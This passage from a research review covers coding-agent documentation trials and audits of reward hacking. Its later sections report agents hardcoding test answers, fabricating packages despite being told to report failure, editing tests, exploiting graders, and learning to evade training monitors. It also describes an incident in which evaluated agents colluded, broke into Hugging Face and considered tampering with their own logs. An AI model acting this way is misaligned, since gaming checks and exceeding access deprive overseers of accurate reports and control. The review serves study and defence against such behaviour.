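An extra 300 words therefore had to raise fidelity by more than 0.1 to be worthwhile. This penalty, rather than the density measure, discourages copying during optimization. On three training files, fidelity reached 1.0, and the descriptions then became shorter. On two files not used in the process, the new instructions raised average fidelity from 0.5 to 1.0 with fewer words. Three repetitions gave similar results, but two files is a very small sample.

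The improved instructions require every import, the exact value of every constant, and the conditions under which each function returns a value or raises an error. Many of the earlier failures had occurred because these details were missing, and documentation for people usually omits some of them. When Arman and Molybog ran the same rebuilding test on pages from OpenWiki, a tool that documents code for agents, two of three files scored zero. One page described the public functions clearly but left out an internal helper that the tests use directly.

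In the next trial, an agent worked from real bug reports for the eleven SymPy files and had to write each file in full, including the fix, without seeing the source file. With the bug report alone, its attempts passed an average of 8% of the tests. Adding descriptions written with the original instructions raised this to 21%, and descriptions written with the optimized instructions raised it to 71%. The model that wrote the descriptions had seen only the unfixed file, so it could not leak the fix.

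Arman and Molybog write that the optimized descriptions were best on ten of the eleven files, but their table shows nine. Some of these files may also have been used to tune the instructions. The average share of tests passed is a lenient measure, since an attempt can rebuild most of a file correctly and still leave the bug in place. Even so, its rise from 0.08 to 0.71 shows that the descriptions conveyed a large part of what the missing code did.

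### When the agent can read the source

Coding agents can normally open the file they are editing. Arman and Molybog repeated the trial with that access and counted a bug as fixed only if every relevant test passed. The short descriptions in the table are about 80 words long. The last column shows results with retrieved experience, which is material the benchmark supplies from related past tasks.

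| Tasks and model | Tasks compared | Bug report alone | With short description | With full description | With retrieved experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-file projects, Qwen 3.6 | 43 | 14 | – | 11 | – |
| Django, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9 | 8 | 4 | – |
| SWE-ContextBench, Django only, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 | 14 | – | – | 15 |
| SWE-ContextBench, Django only, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 15 | 16 | – | – |
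| SWE-ContextBench, all projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58 | 33 | 29 | – | 30 |

No kind of document improved the result by more than one task. The full file descriptions may have done harm, apparently because they led the agent to rewrite the file instead of making a small repair.

A null result like this could also mean that the trial was too insensitive to detect a benefit. Arman and Molybog therefore included the retrieved experience as a positive control, because its developers had reported that it improved results. It raised the number of fixed bugs from 14 to 15 out of 29, which Arman and Molybog take as confirmation that the trial can detect a real gain. But the short description also gained one task, from 15 to 16 out of 32, and they call that difference indistinguishable from zero, so the control failed by the same standard. In the largest run, the retrieved experience even did slightly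 worse than the bug report alone.

The largest run is the better evidence for the null result. With the short description, the agent solved one task that it had failed with the bug report alone, and failed five that it had solved. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 1 point, so a large average benefit is unlikely for that model and that length of description. The comparison leaves out 41 of the benchmark's 99 tasks because at least one condition produced no scorable result, which happened slightly more often when the agent had a document.

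Another of their experiments works better as a positive control. They built three small programs whose code did not show their intended behaviour. One program checks access rules in whatever order it receives them, but the description explains that rules have priorities and that a refusal overrides a permission of equal priority. A weak model had to add a function that follows this policy. With the code alone, it failed all three attempts on each program, and with the description it succeeded every time. OpenWiki's page on the access program did not help, because it accurately described what the code does rather than what its designers intended. So a description can help an agent that has the source if it adds information the source lacks.

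### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now contain a file of advice for coding agents, called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent. It typically describes the project's layout, the tools to use and local conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, tested these files with four agents. It used 300 tasks from popular projects, with files generated by models, and 138 tasks from twelve lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied their own. The table shows the percentage of the 138 tasks that each agent solved, with a standard error of about four points for each figure.

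| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

On average, the generated files lowered success by about 2 points here and by 0.5 points on the popular projects, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Costs rose much more clearly, by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks with generated files and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

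The agents responded to the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the project, which explains the cost. But the overviews did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

Gloaguen and colleagues then deleted the rest of the documentation, including the example code, and repeated the trial with three of the agents. The generated files raised success by an average of 2.7 points and did better than the developers' files. This suggests that the generated files mostly repeated what the agents could already read in the project. It may also explain why some programmers report good results with generated files, since many small projects have little other documentation.

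The grader in this trial checks only whether the code works. A file that gets agents to follow a team's naming convention or use an approved library earns no credit for it. The null result therefore applies to success on the tests and does not cover everything developers use such files for.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in 288 runs on tasks from three Python projects. The agents worked with no context file, with the whole file in every prompt, or with the advice in a set of pages they could consult when they chose. Claude Code's success rates were 53%, 56% and 56% respectively, and Codex's were 59%, 57% and 53%.

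This study is much too small to rule out a useful effect. It used only 17 tasks, 15 of them shared by both agents, and each agent solved most of its tasks either every time or never. Khatri calculates that the design would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that finding a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating the same tasks more often would not help much.

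Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and found none where a missing fact about the project was to blame. In one, the agent was supposed to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but its code instead tried again after the login failed. General advice about a project does not correct this kind of design mistake. One file did change how Claude worked, by warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude then ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. The pattern appeared in only one project and with one agent, but it may be one reason why some studies find that these files save time while Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs.

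### Skills written by people and by agents

The skill files in *SkillsBench* gave much larger gains than any of these project files. Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills, using three combinations of model and software. Before attempting a task, the agent wrote skill files using Anthropic's guide to writing them, and then worked with only those files.

| Software and model | Pass rate without skills (%) | Change with curated skills (points) | Change with self-written skills (points) |
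|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | +24.8 | −11.5 |

The curated skills contain the experience of people who know the field, while the self-written ones contain what the model already believed, but this difference is probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues read through the attempts and found that some agents never opened the files they had written, that writing them took effort away from the task, and that some files contained confidently stated errors. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of writing quality, though it does show that more text in the right format is not enough.

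The average gain from curated skills probably overstates what a developer would see on an arbitrary task. While building the benchmark, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. This makes the benchmark better for comparing skills but removes many of the cases in which a skill is useless. Even among the 87 tasks that remained, the skills lowered success on 13. In some of these, the skill prescribed an elaborate procedure when the agent already had a simpler one that worked.

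The gains were largest in natural science, at 29 points. They were smaller in software engineering (12 points) and mathematics (10 points), where models probably already know more of the standard methods. Very long skill files added only 0.7 points on average, while those of ordinary length added 21.5. The files belong to different tasks, so this comparison does not show that shortening a long file would improve it.

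### Skills revised after failures

An agent can write better skills if it finds out how they perform. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent attempts a task with a skill, and another studies the record of the attempt and revises the skill. A reviewer that has not seen the second agent's reasoning rejects versions that change nothing of substance or that the first agent never opens. Each skill gets at most four new versions. The second agent's written instructions are also a skill, which the system improves in the same way.

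The table gives the pass rates on 83 tasks from *SkillsBench*, with GPT-6 Luna in every role.

| Skill | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Self-written, without feedback | 42.9 |
| Written by an agent with Anthropic's guide | 48.0 |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier optimizer | 54.5 |
| Human-curated | 56.4 |
| Skill∞ with its initial instructions | 55.9 |
| Skill∞ with its improved instructions | 60.7 |

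With feedback, skills by the same model went from slightly harmful to about as good as those that people wrote. Their lead over the human-curated skills is less secure than this improvement, because it depends heavily on the five mathematics tasks, where the optimized skills reached 92% and the human ones 40%. Without those tasks, the overall lead would be little more than one point. The human skills were still better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

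The meaning of the 60.7% depends on how much the test tasks differed from the ones used for optimization. Tao and colleagues optimized the skills on the dataset released with SkillEvolver and tested them on that dataset's 83 SkillsBench tasks. In the main text, they do not specify whether a skill's practice task was the same as its test task, a variant of it, or something else, or whether the tasks used to improve the revising agent's instructions were among the 83. The result is evidence that the skills contain reusable knowledge if the practice and test tasks were different, but if they were the same, it shows how well the system can fit a skill to a known task and its grader.

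The overlap is clearer in their other experiment, where agents had to speed up GPU programs. The researchers optimized one skill on three problems and reported an average speedup of 1.62 on the same three.

The comparison with human-written skills is also uneven. The benchmark's rules required people to write their skills independently of the tasks, and the skills had to pass the leakage screen. An optimizer that sees which checks failed can learn about the grader as well as the work, and may produce a skill that helps only with that grader. Testing the skill on new tasks of the same type, with newly written checks, would show whether it helps with the work or only with the original grader.

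### What the reader could not find elsewhere

The artifacts that helped in these trials supplied correct information that the task required and the reader could not easily get elsewhere. The source of that information seems to matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the artifact. Trial calls and failed attempts show how a tool actually behaves and which steps go wrong. A model adds little when it writes a skill from what it already believes, or summarizes a project that the agent is about to read anyway.

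Blackwell's theorem helps explain why a description with perfect fidelity can be useless to an agent that has the code, since the description is roughly a degraded copy of that code. The rebuilding test withholds the code, which the agent will have in real use, so it rewards descriptions for repeating what the code already contains. This happens even when nobody is gaming the score.

A description should become useful again when the code does not fit in the agent's context. Arman and Molybog found some evidence of this when they let an agent request only selected parts of a file. On most files the description saved nothing, but on one of the largest, the agent succeeded in all three attempts with it and missed success by one test each time without it. They have not yet tested projects too large to fit in context.

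Whether an improvement carries over to new cases depends on what the optimizer learned. Stating exact names, permitted values and conditions helped with tools and files not used in training, and with agents from several companies. Choices about which kinds of information to include carried over less well, because the same choice could help one model and hurt another.

If the agent will be able to read the library's source and make test calls in real use, a fair trial of the payment service's API guide would therefore let it do so both with and without the guide. Some of the questions should have answers that aren't in the source, such as which of two working commands the company plans to withdraw.

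## Audits and incidents in which models pass the check without doing the work

Most of the documentation trials counted a task as done when the agent's code passed its tests, and Arman and Molybog scored their rebuilt files the same way. Tests are the most common form of functional verification, and researchers have measured in some detail how often models pass coding tests without doing the work. An agent can pass this way by four methods.

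- It can fit the visible tests, by writing a program that handles the cases it can see and little else.
- It can exploit leaked data, by finding the answers in the files it was given or on the internet.
- It can interfere with the checking environment, by changing the tests or something they depend on.
- It can exploit the grader, by producing the result the grader looks for in a way the task did not intend.

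### Fitting the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents build 30 pieces of software from scratch. The smallest takes about 1,500 lines of code and the largest, an operating-system kernel, about 110,000. Each agent got a written specification and a set of visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query. With $s_{\text{vis}}$ and $s_{\text{hid}}$ for the shares of visible and hidden tests that a program passes, the gap is

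$$\Delta=s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{hid}}.$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's visible scores exceeded its hidden scores by 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organized its search for better versions. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the task's lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

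In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up when the tests ran. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

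Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap between the visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, though they concede that this agent was not gaming the tests on purpose. An honest programmer of limited skill could produce the same gap. The gap therefore measures how far the visible score overstates quality, not how often agents cheat.

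In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried to separate cheating from honest failure. They gave three commercial agents 154 hard programming problems and left most of the tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. On the 145 well-posed problems, Codex hardcoded answers to particular tests in one solution, and Claude Code did so in three. Google's Gemini CLI did so in none, but it altered the testing script once.

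The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hardcoded the answers to four of these problems, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Some of the nine were practically impossible to pass honestly, so badly made problems can lead models to game the tests.

Claude Code also submitted shortcuts on 21% of the well-posed problems, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify these separately from hacking because a partial solution may be the best an agent can do. Including them would raise Claude Code's hacking rate from 2% to 23%. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similarly unclear case, in which an agent fitted a date library's logic to the settings in the visible tests.

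### Exploiting leaked data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted a shortcut in the data. Agents wrote programs to predict a value from a table of 50 measurements and kept revising them to improve the score on a public test set. A hidden test set without the shortcut showed whether the improvement was real. The study used three kinds of task.

1. Rows from the same source, such as one user, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up that user's earlier values instead of learning a rule that works for new users.
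2. Each row in the public test had near-copies in the training data with the same answer.
3. The labels were coin flips. No honest method could beat 50%, so a higher score had to come from fitting the public labels, the danger in reusing a test set that Dwork and colleagues studied.

Seven agents completed about 180 runs each. Two judge models examined every run, including its hidden score, and found reward hacking in 57.1% of their judgements. The rate was 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. The coin-flip rate was low partly because the judges did not object to an agent reading the labels if its final program did not use them.

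In half of the runs, agents were told only to improve the score, so they could reasonably have taken a user's identity for a legitimate clue. The prompt for the other half explicitly warned against overlapping sources, duplicates and other shortcuts, yet the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, which went from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51% to 59%. Six of the seven agents had named the shortcut or questioned the method themselves in most of their runs that both judges classed as hacking, so ignorance is not a good explanation either.

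Leaks also occur where nobody planted them. At the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman used a model to search the logs of past evaluations for cheating and had people confirm what it found. In Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from old competitions, some agents had looked up published solutions online. In SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software, some had downloaded a later version of the software in which the bug was already fixed. Successful cheating appeared in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench logs. Both figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

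### Interfering with the checking environment

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, studied agents that install a software project's dependencies and often treat passing tests as proof that the installation works. Matter built four small projects that each require a package the agents had no legitimate way to get, so the right response was to report that the setup was impossible. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake version of the package or changed the tests.

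In the controlled runs, which used an existing system called SetupX, the agent replaced the package to make the tests pass in all 16 runs that had no rule against it. When the prompt forbade replacing the package and told the agent to report the problem, the agent still replaced it in 15 of 24 runs. Putting the same rule in the project's documentation barely helped. The agent replaced the package in 21 of 24 runs, compared with 24 of 24 without the rule, and in many runs it never opened the file. SetupX and a second system, Repo2Run, recorded most of the fabricated set-ups as successes.

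Both systems correctly set up a control project whose packages were all available. When Matter deleted components from three real projects, SetupX found the originals in public sources and restored them. SetupX fabricated a component in a fourth project, where the tests needed a secret key that it could not find.

Evaluators can block the simplest form of tampering, editing the tests, by restoring the original tests before grading. SWE-bench Verified does this, and CAISI found that five models had edited test files but none had gained from it. Restoring the tests would not help against a fabricated package, because the package is part of the environment the tests run in.

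### Exploiting the grader

The highest cheating rate in CAISI's logs, 4.8%, came from a benchmark that required agents to use a known security flaw to produce a certain effect on a server. The grader checked only for the effect, and some agents caused it by overloading the server instead. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few of the 15 tasks. A rate like this depends on both how many badly graded tasks a benchmark contains and how readily the models cheat.

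A model can also learn to exploit a grader during training without anyone intending it. Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (April 2026) reports a case from a project that trained four models, each on four mixtures of rewards, to recognize when to decline a question. One reward came from GPT-4o, which compared each answer to a factual question with the correct one. Of the 16 runs, 15 showed nothing unusual. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B on this reward alone, the share of answers GPT-4o approved on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95% after some 400 training steps.

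Three checks led to the cause.

1. Su searched the answers for the correct one. In a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge approved 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. Su does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak of 95%.
2. The judge then graded the same answers five more times. Its approval rate stayed within about a point of 33%, which ruled out chance.
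3. Finally, GPT-4o reformatted answers with headings and bullet points while keeping their content. The untrained model's approval rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3%.

The trained model had learned a layout that the judge scored more highly, including long answers with headings and invented "key context" sections. The reformatting test has two weaknesses. Su says that reformatting barely changed the trained model's own score, but the results include a ten-point rise on the same questions. The model that did the reformatting might also have added correct facts, and repeating the first check would have shown whether it did.

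This judge could see the correct answers, unlike the judges that Wang's small models fooled on mathematics problems, but the trained model still misled it. The separate questions did not expose the problem either, because the same judge graded them.

Su replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt that asks whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because 15 of the 16 original runs were fine with the old instructions.

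### Why the rates cannot be pooled

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, so that a program rather than a judge could record every use. The table lists their average with the figures from the other audits.

| Audit | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible minus hidden pass rate, Claude Code | 43 to 48 points |
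| Gabor and colleagues | Solutions with written-in answers or altered tests, on well-posed problems | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Judgements that found hacking, on tasks with a planted shortcut | 57.1% |
| Matter | Runs that passed although honest success was impossible, without a rule | 100% |
| Hamin and Edelman | Logged attempts that succeeded by cheating, by benchmark and type | At least 0.1% to 4.8% |
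| Roth and colleagues | Sequences of three games with at least one hack | 17.2% |

An average of these figures would not describe any real setting. Some of them count every attempt to cheat, while others count only the successful ones. Prasad and colleagues made cheating advantageous in every run, and Matter made it the only way to pass, while CAISI's benchmarks were not designed to encourage cheating.

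The audits also differ in how they define cheating. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the evaluation, whether or not the model broke a rule or knew the solution was improper. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any run in which the agent changed a protected test file, even if its answer was correct, and notes that a definition based on outcomes would give a different rate. In *EvilGenie*, whether Gemini CLI cheated depends on the definition, because it altered a script but submitted a correct program.

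Hacking rates vary widely even within one audit. In the text games, GPT-5.4 never opened the planted solution files but exploited planted bugs in 28% of sequences. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of the sequences that allowed it. For most models and games, hacking became more common as the games got harder. The most informative comparisons therefore change one thing, such as the prompt, and keep the tasks, models and definition of hacking the same.

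### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass its tests without cheating and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. The best evidence comes from *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

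Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and their scores were on average 24 points below the test scores.

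Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Most of this may not be gaming, since the agents had a single attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The study is also small, and newer models may do better. The result still matters for training, because a reward based on tests doesn't encourage a model to write readable code or to fit it into the project.

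### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

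In the evaluation, each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim at Hugging Face was to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) instead describes the break-in as an attempt to get the answer key. But within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings themselves. They wanted to fool the scorer because they believed, wrongly, that it would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had not used the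 specified flaw. Better protection for the answers would not have removed this motive.

At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, covered mainly one week of events, and relied partly on what the agents wrote about their own motives. As in Matter's experiments, much of the trouble began with tasks that could not be solved honestly.

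### What rewarded cheating teaches a model

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests that it could game, and measured its real performance with complete ones. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the rate on the complete tests rose to a peak of 0.49 after about 100 steps and then fell to 0.12.

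Before cheating became common, the model could already answer direct questions about what the flawed tests would accept and how to exploit them. This ability predicted later cheating. When the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests, cheating subsided but the ability remained, and cheating returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that training a model on coding tasks with exploitable tests can affect its behavior beyond programming. Beigi and colleagues summarize that study and related work as showing that such models later sabotaged unrelated tasks and pretended to share their developers' aims. In Beigi and colleagues' own experiment, versions of the model that reasoned better about exploiting the tests also behaved worse on separate tests of misalignment. Those versions came from different points in training,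 so other changes between them could explain part of the link.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that later versions of o3 followed their grader more. They trained two copies of each model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. They used documents because stating this in the prompt might have led the model to suspect a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

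A late version of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents implied that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that it became honest once it believed honesty earned reward.

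Learning to cheat seems to strengthen a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about the grader. Those beliefs shifted behaviour by 33 points on average in gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and by 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests. Over o3's training, the tendency increased on some tasks but not on others. Højmark and colleagues explain that it may be hard to train away because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers, which leaves training nothing to correct.

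Models differ in how readily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. After training on examples of cheating, gpt-oss models used new exploits unprompted in about 25% of cases, while Qwen models did so in under 5%.

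### Rules and a way to report failure

The easiest remedy is to forbid cheating, but the evidence for it is consistently modest. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating during the training of four models but did not prevent it. In their written reasoning, the models often presented the cheats as precautions against cheating. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate for all five models they tested, though not to zero. Prasad and colleagues had agents assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, but this did not lower the hacking rate, which was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it.

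Matter found a much larger effect by also giving agents a clear way to stop and report the problem. In a simple agent built for the purpose, neither Qwen3.5-Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna fabricated anything in 16 runs. But both existing systems needed a dedicated reporting tool, and Repo2Run also needed a new prompt that put less weight on passing tests. This remedy suits impossible tasks. It helps less when an agent could do the work honestly but a shortcut is easier, as in Prasad and colleagues' tasks.

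### Hidden tests

Hidden tests catch programs that have memorized the visible ones, and in *SpecBench* they exposed the fake compiler at once. They are less reliable for identifying cheating. Among Claude Code's solutions to the well-posed problems in *EvilGenie*, six passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, and two of these were genuine attempts that contained a mistake. Three other solutions were shortcuts that also passed the hidden tests, because those tests came from the same narrow set as the visible ones.

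GPT-5, used as a judge, did better, with one false alarm and no missed known cases on the well-posed problems. However, people mostly reviewed solutions that some automatic check had flagged, so a cheat that fooled every check could have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that hidden tests taken from open-source projects often check for one particular fix, so they may reject a different fix that works. Like any holdout set, hidden tests also become less reliable when developers reuse them to choose between programs.

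Developers could instead show the agent more demanding tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed for several other tasks. Better tests mainly help an agent that has the skill to do the work but had no incentive to do it.

### Training a test writer alongside the coder

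Writing good tests by hand is laborious, so some researchers train a model to write them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced CURE in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests for them. For each problem, the model writes several of each, and the system runs every program on every test.

A program earns reward for passing tests known to be correct. A new test that accepts every correct program earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. If it rejects even one correct program, it loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. Suppose ten programs are correct and six are wrong. A test that accepts all ten and rejects four of the six scores 4. A test that accepts everything scores 0. A test that rejects one of the ten and accepts two of the six scores −2.

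After training, the model can write 16 programs and 16 tests and submit the program that passes the most tests. Wang and colleagues work out when such a vote can be trusted. Let $p$ be the share of generated tests that are correct, $a$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $b$ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. With enough tests, a correct program beats a wrong one if and only if

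$$\mu=p(1-a)-(1-p)\,b>0.$$

If half the tests are correct, $a=0.4$ and $b=0.2$, then $\mu=0.3-0.1=0.2$, and adding tests makes the vote more reliable. But the same model writes both the programs and the tests, and it may misread a problem the same way both times. Wrong programs would then pass wrong tests more often. If this raises $b$ to $0.7$, then $\mu=0.3-0.35=-0.05$, and adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to win.

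Wang and colleagues report that CURE raised the accuracy of single programs by 5.3% and that of programs chosen by vote by 9.0%. It does not require collecting model solutions, but it still needs some correct tests for each training problem. They did not measure whether it reduced gaming, and there is little reason to expect the main design to do so, because the coder's reward comes only from the known tests. They also used the trained model's tests to reward another model. The gains were close to those from known tests, but they were again gains in accuracy, not evidence of less gaming.

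*RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, in which one model learns to write tests that catch a second model's bugs while the second learns to pass them. A small test writer trained this way outperformed GPT-4.1 at writing tests. That should make the visible tests harder to satisfy with a shallow program, but the comparison measured the quality of the tests, not how often the coder cheats.

### Penalties from a monitor

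Wong and colleagues tested penalties while training Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let a program replace the testing procedure. An answer lost reward whenever a monitor flagged it. One monitor was a much larger model that read the answers, and another was a probe, a small classifier applied to the trained model's internal activity. They repeated every experiment ten times.

Most runs with these penalties still ended in cheating. Performance on the real task ended far below that of a model trained without the loophole, and with the probe it fell slightly below the starting model's. The trained model had learned to evade the monitors. With the judge, for example, it followed 29% of its cheating answers with explanations that made the cheating look innocent, compared with 5% without a monitor.

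A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made their errors at random. The simulated monitors did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model that finds a systematic mistake in a real monitor can cheat with little risk, but when errors are random it cannot learn which cheats will get through. Under the simulated 90% monitor, a cheating answer received an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

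A probe trained on examples of this cheat suppressed it completely when the researchers repeated the training runs that had supplied the examples. In new runs it still worked well, but the model's internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's readings. Monitors that intervened more strongly suppressed more cheating but also made the model more likely to learn to evade them. Adding easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor, presumably because honest attempts succeeded more often.

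Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks: answering patients' questions without simply agreeing with them, and writing biographies without inventing facts. With some of the improved designs, the model hacked the reward no more often after training than before. All these results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, so larger models may find evasions that this one did not.
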